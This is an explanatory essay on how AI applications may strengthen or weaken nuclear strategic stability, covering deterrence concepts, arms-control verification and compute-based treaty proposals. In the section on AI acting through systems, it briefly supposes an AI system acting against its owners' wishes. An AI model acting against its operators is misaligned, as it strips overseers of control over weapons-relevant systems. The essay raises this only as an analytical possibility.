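# Why AI's effect on strategic stability depends on how it is used

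## Strategic stability and the nuclear forces it rests on

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to race for advantage. Artificial intelligence (AI) can strengthen or weaken it. Software that recognises objects in images can search satellite pictures for the trucks that carry a rival's nuclear missiles, and a state that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them early. Similar software can check data from warning sensors faster than people can, giving leaders more time to discover that an alarm is false. The political scientist Michael Horowitz describes both possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He thinks there is not yet enough evidence to choose between them, because militaries are still at an early stage of bringing AI into nuclear systems.

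AI in this setting means software that recognises patterns, gives advice or acts on its own. Examples include a program that flags missile launchers in a photograph, a language model that summarises intelligence for a general, and the software that lets a drone search an area without an operator. Most AI now depends on machine learning, in which a program works out patterns from example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. AI is an enabling technology, meaning that it affects many areas of military and intelligence practice without itself being a weapon. States keep mostly secret how far they have built it into their nuclear systems. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report a working assumption that AI is used mainly for support jobs, such as predicting maintenance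 and running training simulators, and has no large part in targeting or launch authority.

### What the term means

Analysts have never agreed on a definition of strategic stability. In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (2020), Christopher Chyba, a Princeton professor of astrophysics and international affairs, divides it into two parts. Crisis stability means that states do not escalate to nuclear use even in a crisis, which may include a conventional war. This requires that no state chooses to strike first, because each expects devastating retaliation, and that the situation can withstand mistakes. Arms race stability holds when the powers have incentives to avoid cycles of action and reaction, which are expensive and can end in deployments that make a first strike more tempting.

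*Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) treats the two parts as one phenomenon on different timescales, since a state that fears a nuclear attack can fire within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, move existing weapons within months or build new ones over years. Acton's example of a slower response is the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba. In early 1962 Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer, and this seems to have been part of the reason for his decision. His attempt to fix a weakness led to the worst crisis of the Cold War.

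Acton's definition is narrower than Chyba's. He calls a relationship stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its nuclear posture out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. For Horowitz, stability means that countries perceive a stable balance of power, in capabilities and intentions, so that none of them need to start or escalate a war unless they do so deliberately.

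These definitions give different answers in some cases. If a state that is losing a conventional war fires one nuclear weapon to make its enemy back down, crisis stability has failed by Chyba's definition. It has not failed by Acton's, because the state did not fear an imminent nuclear attack, and Horowitz's wording also seems to allow the strike, since the escalation was deliberate. If a missile launches through a malfunction, Chyba and Horowitz would both count that as a failure of stability, but Acton's definition doesn't obviously cover it, since nobody acted out of fear. Many worries about AI concern errors of this sort, so Chyba's definition probably fits the subject better.

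Acton keeps the term narrow because different motives for first use call for different remedies. Making missiles harder to destroy helps a state that fears a first strike but does little for one that relies on nuclear threats because its army is weak. There may also be trade-offs. Some American strategists want adversaries to worry about a disarming strike because they think the worry deters aggression, and a broad definition would hide what they are giving up. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) records a related objection from Elbridge Colby, then an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses and now a senior Pentagon official, to definitions concerned only with limiting incentives for nuclear use.

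Acton fully accepts the older complaint that wars start for political reasons and not because of the characteristics of missiles. He claims only that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is much better if nobody feels pressure to shoot first.

### Why surviving forces deter

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It deters because an attacker who cannot prevent retaliation gains nothing from attacking. It also lets the defender wait and find out what is happening before responding. Without it, each side has to worry that the other fears an attack and may strike first, so one side may strike only because it expects the other to. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in 1960. Van Hooft, Boswinkel and Sweijs (2022), in *Shifting sands of strategic stability*,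 use the blunter phrase "use-it-or-lose-it".

A state that wrongly thinks its forces are vulnerable will behave much like one whose forces really are. This is the basis for Horowitz's main prediction, that states highly confident in their second-strike forces will be less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear systems, while insecure states will be more tempted to do so.

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. How states protect their weapons from such attacks depends on where they keep them.

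**Silos** are reinforced underground shafts that protect missiles from all but very close hits. An attacker knows exactly where they are but has to land a warhead very near each one. The United States spreads its land-based missiles across 450 silos, according to the Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent*. Reinforcement has lost much of its value as weapons have become more accurate. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), estimate that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would have about a 90 percent chance now. Firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and would leave about 20 today. Firing two at each would now leave about 2, provided that one miss does not make another more likely. These are averages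 from a simple model that an attacker could not count on, and even two surviving missiles could destroy cities.

**Mobile missiles** ride on road vehicles. The vehicles are easy to destroy, so the missiles survive by moving, which keeps the enemy from knowing where to aim. Chyba describes them as an answer to accurate warheads, since a large warhead that lands within a hundred metres will defeat any amount of concrete. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, the Soviets reasoned that once the launchers had spread out over a wide area, often under forest, an attacker would need vastly more warheads to be sure of destroying them. The launchers are less protected before they spread out, and states generally keep a large part of their forces off alert in peacetime.

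**Submarines** survive by hiding underwater. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* lists 14 American submarines that carry ballistic missiles, and Britain keeps at least one on patrol at all times. Most strategists regard them as the most secure force, although Lieber and Press point out that during parts of the Cold War the US Navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Getting orders to submarines is also difficult. Rose Gottemoeller (2021), who led the American side in the New START negotiations, thinks Russia and China benefit from keeping their emphasis on land-based forces because communication is simpler on land.

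### Command, warning and the routes to nuclear use

Missiles that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. An attacker might try to destroy this system instead of the weapons. A state that fears such an attack may authorize local commanders in advance to fire, a practice strategists call pre-delegation.

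A state may also adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land, so that vulnerable missiles leave their silos in time. Acton writes that Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on striking before an expected American attack, and that planners added launch on warning and delayed retaliation from the early 1970s. Chyba estimates that a long-range missile attack on the United States would take about thirty minutes, and cites an estimate of fourteen minutes for an American submarine missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away. Detection, assessment and a leader's decision must all fit within that time. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American, and report that China is developing a similar missile posture.

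Chyba's account of crisis stability implies three routes to nuclear use:

- A state deliberately strikes first, because it expects to gain by it or fears that waiting would be worse.
- Leaders escalate because they have false information or have misread what they see. An enemy may have planted the false information, or a sensor may have produced it by accident.
- Command and control breaks down, and somebody or something launches a weapon without a valid order.

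Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, uses different categories: deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Escalation is inadvertent when one side takes an intentional step that the other wrongly sees as escalatory, and accidental when it starts with a malfunction or some other unplanned event. A faulty sensor that misleads a president would be accidental in her scheme but misread information in Chyba's, so it helps to check which scheme an author is using before comparing claims about "accidents".

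A measure that closes one of these routes can open another. Launch on warning makes a disarming strike less attractive, because the attacker's warheads may hit empty silos, but it leaves leaders far more exposed to a false report. Moving mobile missiles out of their bases in a crisis protects them, but Acton notes that it raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch, especially if combined with pre-delegation. He adds that the enemy may read the movement as preparation for an attack.

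The effect of a technology can also depend on where a state puts it. Chyba's example is the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several warheads to different targets. Suppose a missile in a silo carries ten warheads. An attacker could use two warheads to destroy all ten, whereas the same attack on a single-warhead missile would use up more warheads than it destroyed. MIRVs in vulnerable silos therefore give an attacker a reason to strike first. MIRVs on submarines that nobody can find offer no such target, and Chyba considers them less threatening, although he adds that more warheads at sea may still make the other side fear an overwhelming first strike. A submarine that patrols close to an enemy's coast can also launch its missiles with very little warning.

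### The state of nuclear treaties in 2026

Formal limits on these forces have largely lapsed. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Actual totals could be slightly higher because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead (Lieber and Press, 2023, *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*). It expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), the University of Pennsylvania research centre that Horowitz directs, attributes the failure to extend it mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough, given China's build-up.

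The two countries now have no agreed ceiling on their deployed strategic weapons for the first time since 1972. Shortly before the treaty expired, Knox (2026) estimated in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that they could field hundreds of additional weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Neither has to do so, but each must now plan with less knowledge of the other, because the treaty's declarations and inspections ended with its limits. According to Chyba, that kind of monitoring reassured each side that the other held no secret advantage.

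The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is also in trouble. Under it, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the states that had them agreed to work towards disarmament. Its members meet roughly every five years to review it. The latest review ended on 22 May 2026 without consensus on a final document, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. It was the third in a row to end that way, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

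## What makes a technology enabling rather than a weapon

New START relied on counts of warheads and launchers, which Russia and the United States declared and inspectors checked. Nobody could write such a treaty about electricity, and whether one is possible for AI depends on what sort of technology AI is. The literature has four terms for classifying it, which authors often use as if they meant the same thing.

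### Four overlapping terms

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) defines a *weapon* as an object that states use to injure enemy personnel or damage their equipment. It defines a *weapon platform* as weapons combined with a vehicle or delivery system that can reach the enemy, such as a warship or a rocket. The phrase "weapon system" usually covers both.

AI is an *enabling technology* because its military effects are broad and it is not itself a weapon. It can steer an uncrewed vehicle, interpret drone footage or help a commander direct a battle. Chyba contrasts AI with the hypersonic glide vehicle, which is a weapon system. Horowitz had drawn a similar contrast two years earlier in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which likened AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile, a submarine or a tank.

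A *dual-use technology* has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe point out that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, and that every modern arms control agreement limits something with a civilian use. So whether a technology is dual-use can't explain why states manage to limit some technologies and not others.

A *general-purpose technology* has to pass a stricter test. Economists developed the idea to explain economic growth, and the usual starting point is a 1995 article by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, apply it to armed forces. They give three criteria:

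- The technology keeps improving over a long period, with a whole field of research behind it.
- It is pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it in many different ways.
- It has strong complementarities, meaning that users get the full benefit only after changing related technologies as well. Electrifying factories, for example, depended on new machine tools that could each run on their own motor.

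Every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but the reverse is not true. An enabling technology can be neither. Stealth, for example, improves many armaments by making aircraft and other weapons harder to detect, but Horowitz describes its purpose as fundamentally military.

AI fits all three non-weapon descriptions. Its effects are especially hard to foresee because it is general-purpose, so strategists have to work out what its applications will be as well as their consequences. Nuclear fission had a small set of military applications, essentially the bomb, and strategists still spent decades working out the consequences.

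### Hard cases

A hypersonic glide vehicle is clearly a weapon because it exists to deliver an attack, even though it may contain enabling technologies. A rocket lifts it into the upper atmosphere, and it then glides to its target at more than five times the speed of sound, carrying a nuclear or conventional warhead.

Aircraft engines are a less obvious case because airlines and air forces both buy them, they keep improving, and better engines prompt changes elsewhere in the aircraft. But they fail on pervasiveness, because they do only one kind of job. Ding and Dafoe suggest a rough test based on language. People speak of the computerisation of the military, but there is no equivalent word for aircraft engines. Computers meet all three criteria, and their ability to process large amounts of data helps with targeting, supply, code-breaking and much else.

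A single field can produce both an enabling technology and weapons. In the online appendix to their article, Vaynman and Volpe classify programs designed to break into or disrupt computer systems as weapons, but not information technology as a whole.

A trained targeting model, such as a program that has learned to recognise missile launchers in photographs, similarly cannot damage anything by itself. Vaynman and Volpe's rules would treat it as an enhancement to other armaments, like a sensor or a guidance package. If it is installed on an armed drone, it becomes part of a weapon platform. Horowitz observes that an autonomous version of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone now flown by a remote pilot, would look the same from the outside because only the software would differ. AI is a general-purpose technology, but the targeting model is an application of it that does one task. A good deal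 of confusion comes from treating the two as the same thing.

Surveillance satellites inflict no damage, so they are not weapons in the ordinary sense. Chyba lists persistent surveillance among the capabilities that could help a state carry out a first strike, a category he keeps separate from both weapons and broad enabling technologies. A satellite that can approach another to repair it can also sabotage it. Whether it is a weapon depends on its owner's intentions, which photographs cannot show.

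### Electricity and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe studied electricity from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War to learn how a general-purpose technology changes military power. They compared it with the submarine, which entered navies in the same period and also changed how states fought, but had few uses outside war. If the two technologies affected the same countries differently, the countries' military cultures or the rivalries of the time could not easily explain the difference. They drew on engineering journals, the writings of officers who introduced electrical equipment, and the records of British tribunals that heard appeals against conscription.

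Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, electric firing of guns, telephones and radio. These were all useful, and together they changed a great deal, but none was decisive alone. The dreadnought, the outstanding battleship of the early twentieth century, depended on electrical communications and range finders to hit distant targets. People at the time had expected electricity to produce decisive weapons. A 1911 magazine article imagined that in the warfare of 1950, invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from afar.

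Some of the effect came indirectly, through industry. Electric motors made mass production possible, and by the Second World War American factories could build over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. Submarine technology, by contrast, did little for civilian productivity.

The effects also came late. The dynamo dates from 1866, yet American factories did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Navies adopted submarines much faster. The US Navy introduced what historians generally consider the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets.

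Ding and Dafoe argue that the countries that benefited were those with a strong civilian electrical industry, because that is where the engineers and equipment were. Before the First World War, a US Army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Britain had a large electrical sector to draw on, but Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the means to encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans learned the Russian marching orders, and about 100,000 Russian soldiers were captured. Yet Russia kept much closer to Britain in submarines. Its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant vessels in the Baltic in 1916–17, while British submarines there sank fifteen, and in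 1912 it had launched the world's first submarine built to lay mines.

The best evidence is the Russian contrast. Russia was a poor country with a capable navy, and it was able to master submarines but failed to electrify its army, as one would expect from Ding and Dafoe's theory. The finding that submarines had narrow effects is weaker evidence, because Ding and Dafoe chose submarines as an example of a narrow technology. Submarines and electricity are also not fully separate, since submarines ran on electric batteries underwater and the war exposed Russia's dependence on Germany for diesel-electric engines. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge the limits of a single case.

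### Do leaders keep their lead?

If AI follows the same course, countries with both strong militaries and strong AI industries may keep or extend their advantage. In a 2018 article that is the usual counterpoint, Horowitz expected AI capabilities to spread quickly and narrow the gap between the United States, China and others if commercial firms continued to drive AI and military algorithms stayed close to civilian ones.

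In Horowitz's other scenario, the most important military uses come out of defence research, or computing costs shut out all but the richest states and companies, and early adopters keep their lead. Horowitz also puts great weight on organisation. Every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them into a new way of moving armies. So the disagreement is fairly small, and mostly about how much access to a technology is worth to a military that has not reorganised around it. Ding and Dafoe answer that acquiring one dynamo does not electrify an army.

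A single application of AI may matter more for strategic stability than a state's overall progress in the technology. Ding and Dafoe note that Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat by jamming Japanese radio in 1904, even though it lagged badly in electrification overall. A state that is behind in AI could also be early with one application, and that may be enough to frighten a nuclear-armed rival. Image analysis is a good candidate. Horowitz expected militaries to adopt it relatively easily, because software that sorts drone footage doesn't threaten anybody's career or require a new kind of force.

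The same caution applies to timing. Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI takes as long as electricity did, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They also mention evidence that such delays have shortened from one general-purpose technology to the next. Software can also spread more easily than wiring, because once somebody has trained an algorithm, others can run it with far less computing power than the training took. Their estimate concerns the transformation of whole militaries, so it is little help in predicting when a particular state will have a particular targeting model.

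### Which technologies states can limit

Vaynman and Volpe ask why dual-use technologies differ so much in how well arms control works for them. They propose two dimensions.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on whether the two look different, whether states develop and deploy them differently, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. When distinguishability is low, a state can pass off violations as civilian use, so its rivals need closer monitoring to catch them.

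*Integration* is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe based this measure on the economics of general-purpose technologies, using a technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. When integration is high, inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others. Inspectors who visit a drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones could learn how the country builds all its drones, including designs a foreign competitor would want.

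Low distinguishability thus makes inspections necessary, and high integration makes them dangerous to accept. Combining the two dimensions gives four zones:

| Zone | Military and civilian uses | Integration | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Easy to tell apart | Low | Long-range rockets since 1970 | The superpowers agreed limits on missiles in the SALT talks without on-site inspections |
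| Detection constraint | Hard to tell apart | Low | Nuclear technology | States accepted intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Disclosure constraint | Easy to tell apart | High | Naval vessels | The treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships, and each state checked with its own intelligence |
| Dead zone | Hard to tell apart | High | Space technology since 1970 | Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |

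To test this, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a data set of 24 armament technologies, from machine guns to cyber weapons. Some changed character over time, so the set covers 29 episodes. Two fall in the permissive zone, six under the detection constraint, sixteen under the disclosure constraint and five in the dead zone. They graded 23 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. They already knew how each case had ended when they scored the technologies and the outcomes, so such a favorable result deserves some caution.

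The cases that changed zones are more persuasive than the tally. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections of both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites above ground. In a 1971 intelligence estimate, American analysts could easily tell the two apart, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Better reconnaissance satellites surely helped, but Vaynman and Volpe found that the estimate cited physical differences between the rockets.

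By contrast, space weapons became harder to distinguish from other spacecraft. In the 1960s American intelligence was confident it could recognise a Soviet satellite carrying nuclear weapons, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned such weapons in orbit, had no verification provisions. By the late 1970s spacecraft could do many jobs, and both armed forces and businesses relied on them. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify, and that the inspections it would require could reveal too much sensitive information.

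### Why AI looks like a dead-zone technology

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A military AI system may look exactly like a civilian one from the outside, with any sign of its purpose only in its code. Telling them apart would require access to the inner workings of both. But AI is spreading through armed forces and economies, so such access could expose weaknesses in many other systems. Vaynman and Volpe think these problems will remain even after states better understand what AI can do.

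This is a forecast, and the data set supports it only indirectly. Vaynman and Volpe left out enabling technologies because they were studying agreements about armaments. In an appendix, they briefly code some of the excluded technologies, and they rate electricity, semiconductors, the Global Positioning System and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No treaty limits any of these technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe warn against treating that as support for the theory, because states had little to gain from limiting them. Likewise, if states never agree to limit AI as a whole, this may be partly because few of them want to.

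This objection does not undermine the point about verification, which Chyba supports with a different argument. A state that builds missile defences has to test them where rivals can watch, but its advances in AI may stay hidden until it uses them, and perhaps afterwards. Rivals who cannot see these advances are more likely to assume the worst, and may then adopt a posture in which they would use nuclear weapons more readily. He concludes that arms control based on effective verification is hard to apply to enabling technologies.

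Particular applications of AI can be easier to limit, because many of them need hardware that other states can see. Software that searches for missile launchers needs pictures, which may come from satellites that other states can track and count. Autonomous ships are also visible. But a count does not reveal what each satellite is for, which is why space technology is in the dead zone even though satellites can be seen. A cap on satellites would restrict how often a state can photograph a given road, but it would not stop the state from improving the software that examines the photographs. Such a cap would limit one application only loosely, but nobody has devised even a loose limit for AI in general.

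Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities. The 1925 Geneva Protocol did something like this for chemical and biological weapons. It prohibited their use in war, which other states could observe, but not their production. Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear use are similar. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge a drawback, which is that a violation comes to light only once it has already caused harm, but they think this risk may be tolerable. It seems tolerable for harassment of satellites or intrusions into networks, but much less so when the violation could be a nuclear launch.

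### Replies since 2025

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe still reject proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the host's conventional forces, whereas inspectors of a large AI model would probably need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the state uses it.

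Vaynman and Volpe add that AI changes how easily other weapons can be distinguished from civilian technology. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so a cargo vessel fitted with AI navigation and missile launchers could pass for an ordinary merchant ship. They expect effects like this to dominate unless governments intervene. The history of rockets shows that governments can intervene. Missiles and space launchers became different because planners chose different sites and fuels for them. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry digital watermarks or run on separate hardware. This might help verify the systems that members declare, but it would help much less with systems they keep secret. The detailed rules are left to later work.

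Other authors look for a part of AI that can be counted, and most choose computing power. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates civilian and military AI as inseparable and software as hard to observe, but large-scale computing as partly observable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would gather nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. Its commentary argues that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are, and that smaller ones would need more domestic oversight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) urges governments to start tracking chips now and advises against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, where inspectors would have trouble getting in.

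*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses Vaynman and Volpe's framework to reach a more hopeful conclusion. It accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, on the grounds that a project to build it would need enormous, recognisable data centres and that no economy yet depends on the result. The second point, about integration, is weaker than it looks because the data centres that could train such a system also serve ordinary customers. The paper also concedes that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing.

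*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the largest computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology in how easily they can be monitored. Their size, heavy power consumption and dependence on a concentrated supply of chips help monitors. But the same cluster may also serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who checks whether a training run stayed below an agreed size could learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power and which sites do secret work. With better analytical tools, monitors can catch more violations but also learn more secrets from the same data, so a state may respond by offering less access. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of capability, because developers can make a model more capable without a new training run by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

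Daley's historical example is the 1963 negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each number was a political judgement, not a seismological one, about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspection.

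Limits on computing power would cover only the largest projects, even if they worked. *The Manhattan Trap* proposes leaving military drones and systems that automate cyberattacks to separate agreements, because a treaty covering all AI development would not be feasible. A program that picks out missile launchers in satellite images would presumably fall outside the main treaty too.

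## The argument that AI's effect varies by application

States that cannot limit AI as a whole have to decide which uses of it to worry about. Chyba expects AI's effect on strategic stability to vary widely from one application to another. Many other writers agree, usually without setting out the reasoning, which comes down to four premises:

1. AI affects stability only through some system that uses it.
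2. Stability depends on several separate things.
3. Different applications of AI change different things on that list, and in different directions.
4. The same application has different effects depending on who deploys it, against which forces, and when.

If these premises are true, AI has no single effect on strategic stability. Someone who doubts premise 3 because they think nearly all military uses of AI are dangerous could still reach the conclusion through premise 4.

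### AI acts through systems

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin points out that machine learning is still a way of programming computers, and that the computers differ little in principle from those of the past eighty years. As with any program, a machine learning model's effect on the risk of nuclear war depends on what it does and what it is connected to. An image-recognition model, for example, affects that risk only when somebody connects it to a satellite feed, a warning display or a weapon.

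An obvious counterexample to premise 1 is a system that does not exist. Since states react to the threats they believe in, Chyba thinks that even adopting a technology very imperfectly could affect stability. A government may put its missile launchers on higher alert because of software that doesn't work or that its rival never installed. Premise 1 should therefore say that AI affects stability through systems that use it or that a rival believes use it. This wider version seems right, because even a mistaken fear is usually about something specific. A state that fears for its launchers will disperse them or build decoys, while one that fears for its communications is more likely to give local commanders authority to fire.

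States may also worry about a rival's overall lead in AI, which OpenAI suggests could matter more than narrow military uses. Premise 1 would be harder to defend if an AI system began to act against its owners' wishes, a possibility Chyba mentions only in passing. Such a system would still need some network or weapon to act through, but a military's list of approved uses would be a poor guide to the danger.

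### What stability depends on

Chyba offers eleven questions for judging a new technology, grouped along three axes. He wrote them for technologies of every kind, so many of his examples don't involve AI.

Four questions concern *pace and diffusion*, meaning how fast a technology develops and how easily it spreads among the major powers:

- Is it a weapon system or an enabling technology? States could write a treaty that counts hypersonic glide vehicles, but not one that counts AI.
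- Do its cost, complexity and commercial uses suggest that it will spread quickly? Biotechnology is becoming cheaper so fast that Chyba thinks its continued spread is inevitable. Fast diffusion may leave the first state to adopt a technology with little advantage.
- Will important advances stay hidden from rivals? A state can develop a cyber weapon without any test that outsiders could observe.
- Does the technology change faster than states can negotiate about it? Chyba thinks hypersonic weapons develop slowly enough for negotiators to keep up, and implies that AI does not.

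Four more concern *deterrence and defence*:

- Could an attack with the technology do enough damage to provoke a nuclear response? The Obama administration declined to declare that American nuclear weapons existed solely to deter nuclear attack, and one important reason was the threat of advanced biological weapons.
- Can the victim tell who attacked? Tracking systems would probably trace a missile to its launch point, but a cyberattack or an engineered disease could leave the source in doubt. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous is harder to deter.
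- Could a rival mistake its use for preparation for a first strike? A country that finds intruders in the computers of its early-warning satellites may not know whether they want information, an advantage in a conventional war, or to blind it before a nuclear attack.
- Is there a credible defence, and is the defence itself stabilising? Better disease surveillance blunts a biological attack and threatens nobody, whereas missile defence can weaken a rival's ability to retaliate.

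The last three concern *crisis decision-making*:

- Does the technology improve first-strike capabilities so much that a rival would fire sooner, or with less thought? Chyba's example is the combination of multiple warheads with enough accuracy to destroy hardened silos.
- Does it change how much time leaders have, or how well they understand events? Jamming a warning satellite would leave them less sure whether an attack was under way. Quantum encryption, which China began testing on its Micius satellite in 2016, could help them by making it harder for an enemy to insert false data.
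- Would the deployment be prone to "normal accidents"? The theory of that name holds that serious failures are especially likely in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and too quickly for people to step in. Chyba applies it to a proposal by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two deterrence scholars with the US Air Force. They suggested that, because new Russian weapons could leave leaders too little time, the United States might need an AI system that detects an attack and directs its nuclear forces according to decisions made in advance.

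The axes overlap, as Chyba says, but a measure can help on one and do little on another. Suppose the United States could launch replacements within hours for any warning satellites that an enemy destroyed. That might strengthen deterrence by discouraging attacks on the satellites, but it would do little for a president in a crisis who feared that missiles would follow within thirty minutes. Satellites that are hard to destroy would help that president more.

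Chyba gives no way to combine the answers. The political scientist Ryan Grauer raised the same difficulty in *Article Review 137* (2020), about a 2019 collection of articles on emerging technologies. He supposes that a treaty stops hypersonic weapons from causing arms races or tempting anybody to strike first in a crisis, but that they still encourage escalation once a war has begun. There is no agreed rule for deciding whether strategic stability has then gone up or down. This problem supports premise 2, because it would not arise if stability were one thing. It also means that two analysts could answer all eleven questions identically and still disagree about whether a technology is dangerous.

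The questions about pace and diffusion pose a more serious problem for the argument, because their answers are much the same for every application of AI. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports on a meeting whose participants contrasted nuclear technology, which states developed and tightly controlled, with AI research, which private companies overwhelmingly drive. If states assume the worst about what a rival's military is secretly doing with that research, then AI makes rivals more afraid of each other however it is used.

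That is probably the best reason to doubt the conclusion, but it applies to some states more than others, because how much a state fears hidden progress depends on what that progress could do to it. A country with submarines it considers impossible to find can tolerate much more uncertainty about a rival's software than a country with a few dozen missiles on trucks. The general answer about pace may also be less alarming than it looks. Perry World House argues that the speed of AI research matters less for reducing nuclear risk than how quickly militaries can absorb it, which is slow enough to leave time for useful agreements.

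### Different uses, different directions

Some applications of AI threaten the weapons a state needs for retaliation, while others affect what its leaders know or who can give an order to fire. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), an American non-profit, examined the effects of combining AI with other commercial technologies. It lists risks, including AI-enabled attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security, and opportunities, including greater confidence in warnings of attack and more stability in arms competition.

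The same satellite images that can help an attacker look for missiles can also help outsiders check a government's nuclear threats. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* describes how, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, optical and radar satellites let observers compare Russian nuclear threats with what they could see on the ground. A threat that nobody can check may frighten an opponent into a hasty response, so public images that show no unusual activity could calm a crisis.

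A single application can both strengthen and weaken stability. An uncrewed submarine or bomber could stay on patrol for months, which might give a country with a small arsenal a more reliable means of retaliation. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz's 2026 article, also raises the fear that such craft would be more prone to accidents in a crisis, because nobody aboard could make a judgement. People also see giving AI the authority to launch as both dangerous and potentially stabilising, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. The AI could launch weapons by accident, but an enemy who knew that retaliation was automatic might be less likely to attack. Whether a state should accept that risk depends on whether it has more reason to fear an enemy's attack or an accidental launch by its own system. A state with secure forces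 surely has more reason to fear the accident, since its enemy already expects retaliation.

Nearly all of this is reasoning about what AI could do, and there is little evidence yet of what it has done. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, which opens a journal roundtable on emerging technologies, list ways AI, cyber operations and satellites could erode stability and ways they could support it. AI might erode it by helping an attacker find mobile missiles, or support it by helping leaders distinguish real signals from noise in a crisis. Trinkunas and Lin also note that heavy use of new technology in the Ukraine war has not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. This is weak evidence, since the war has included few attacks on the things that matter most for nuclear stability.

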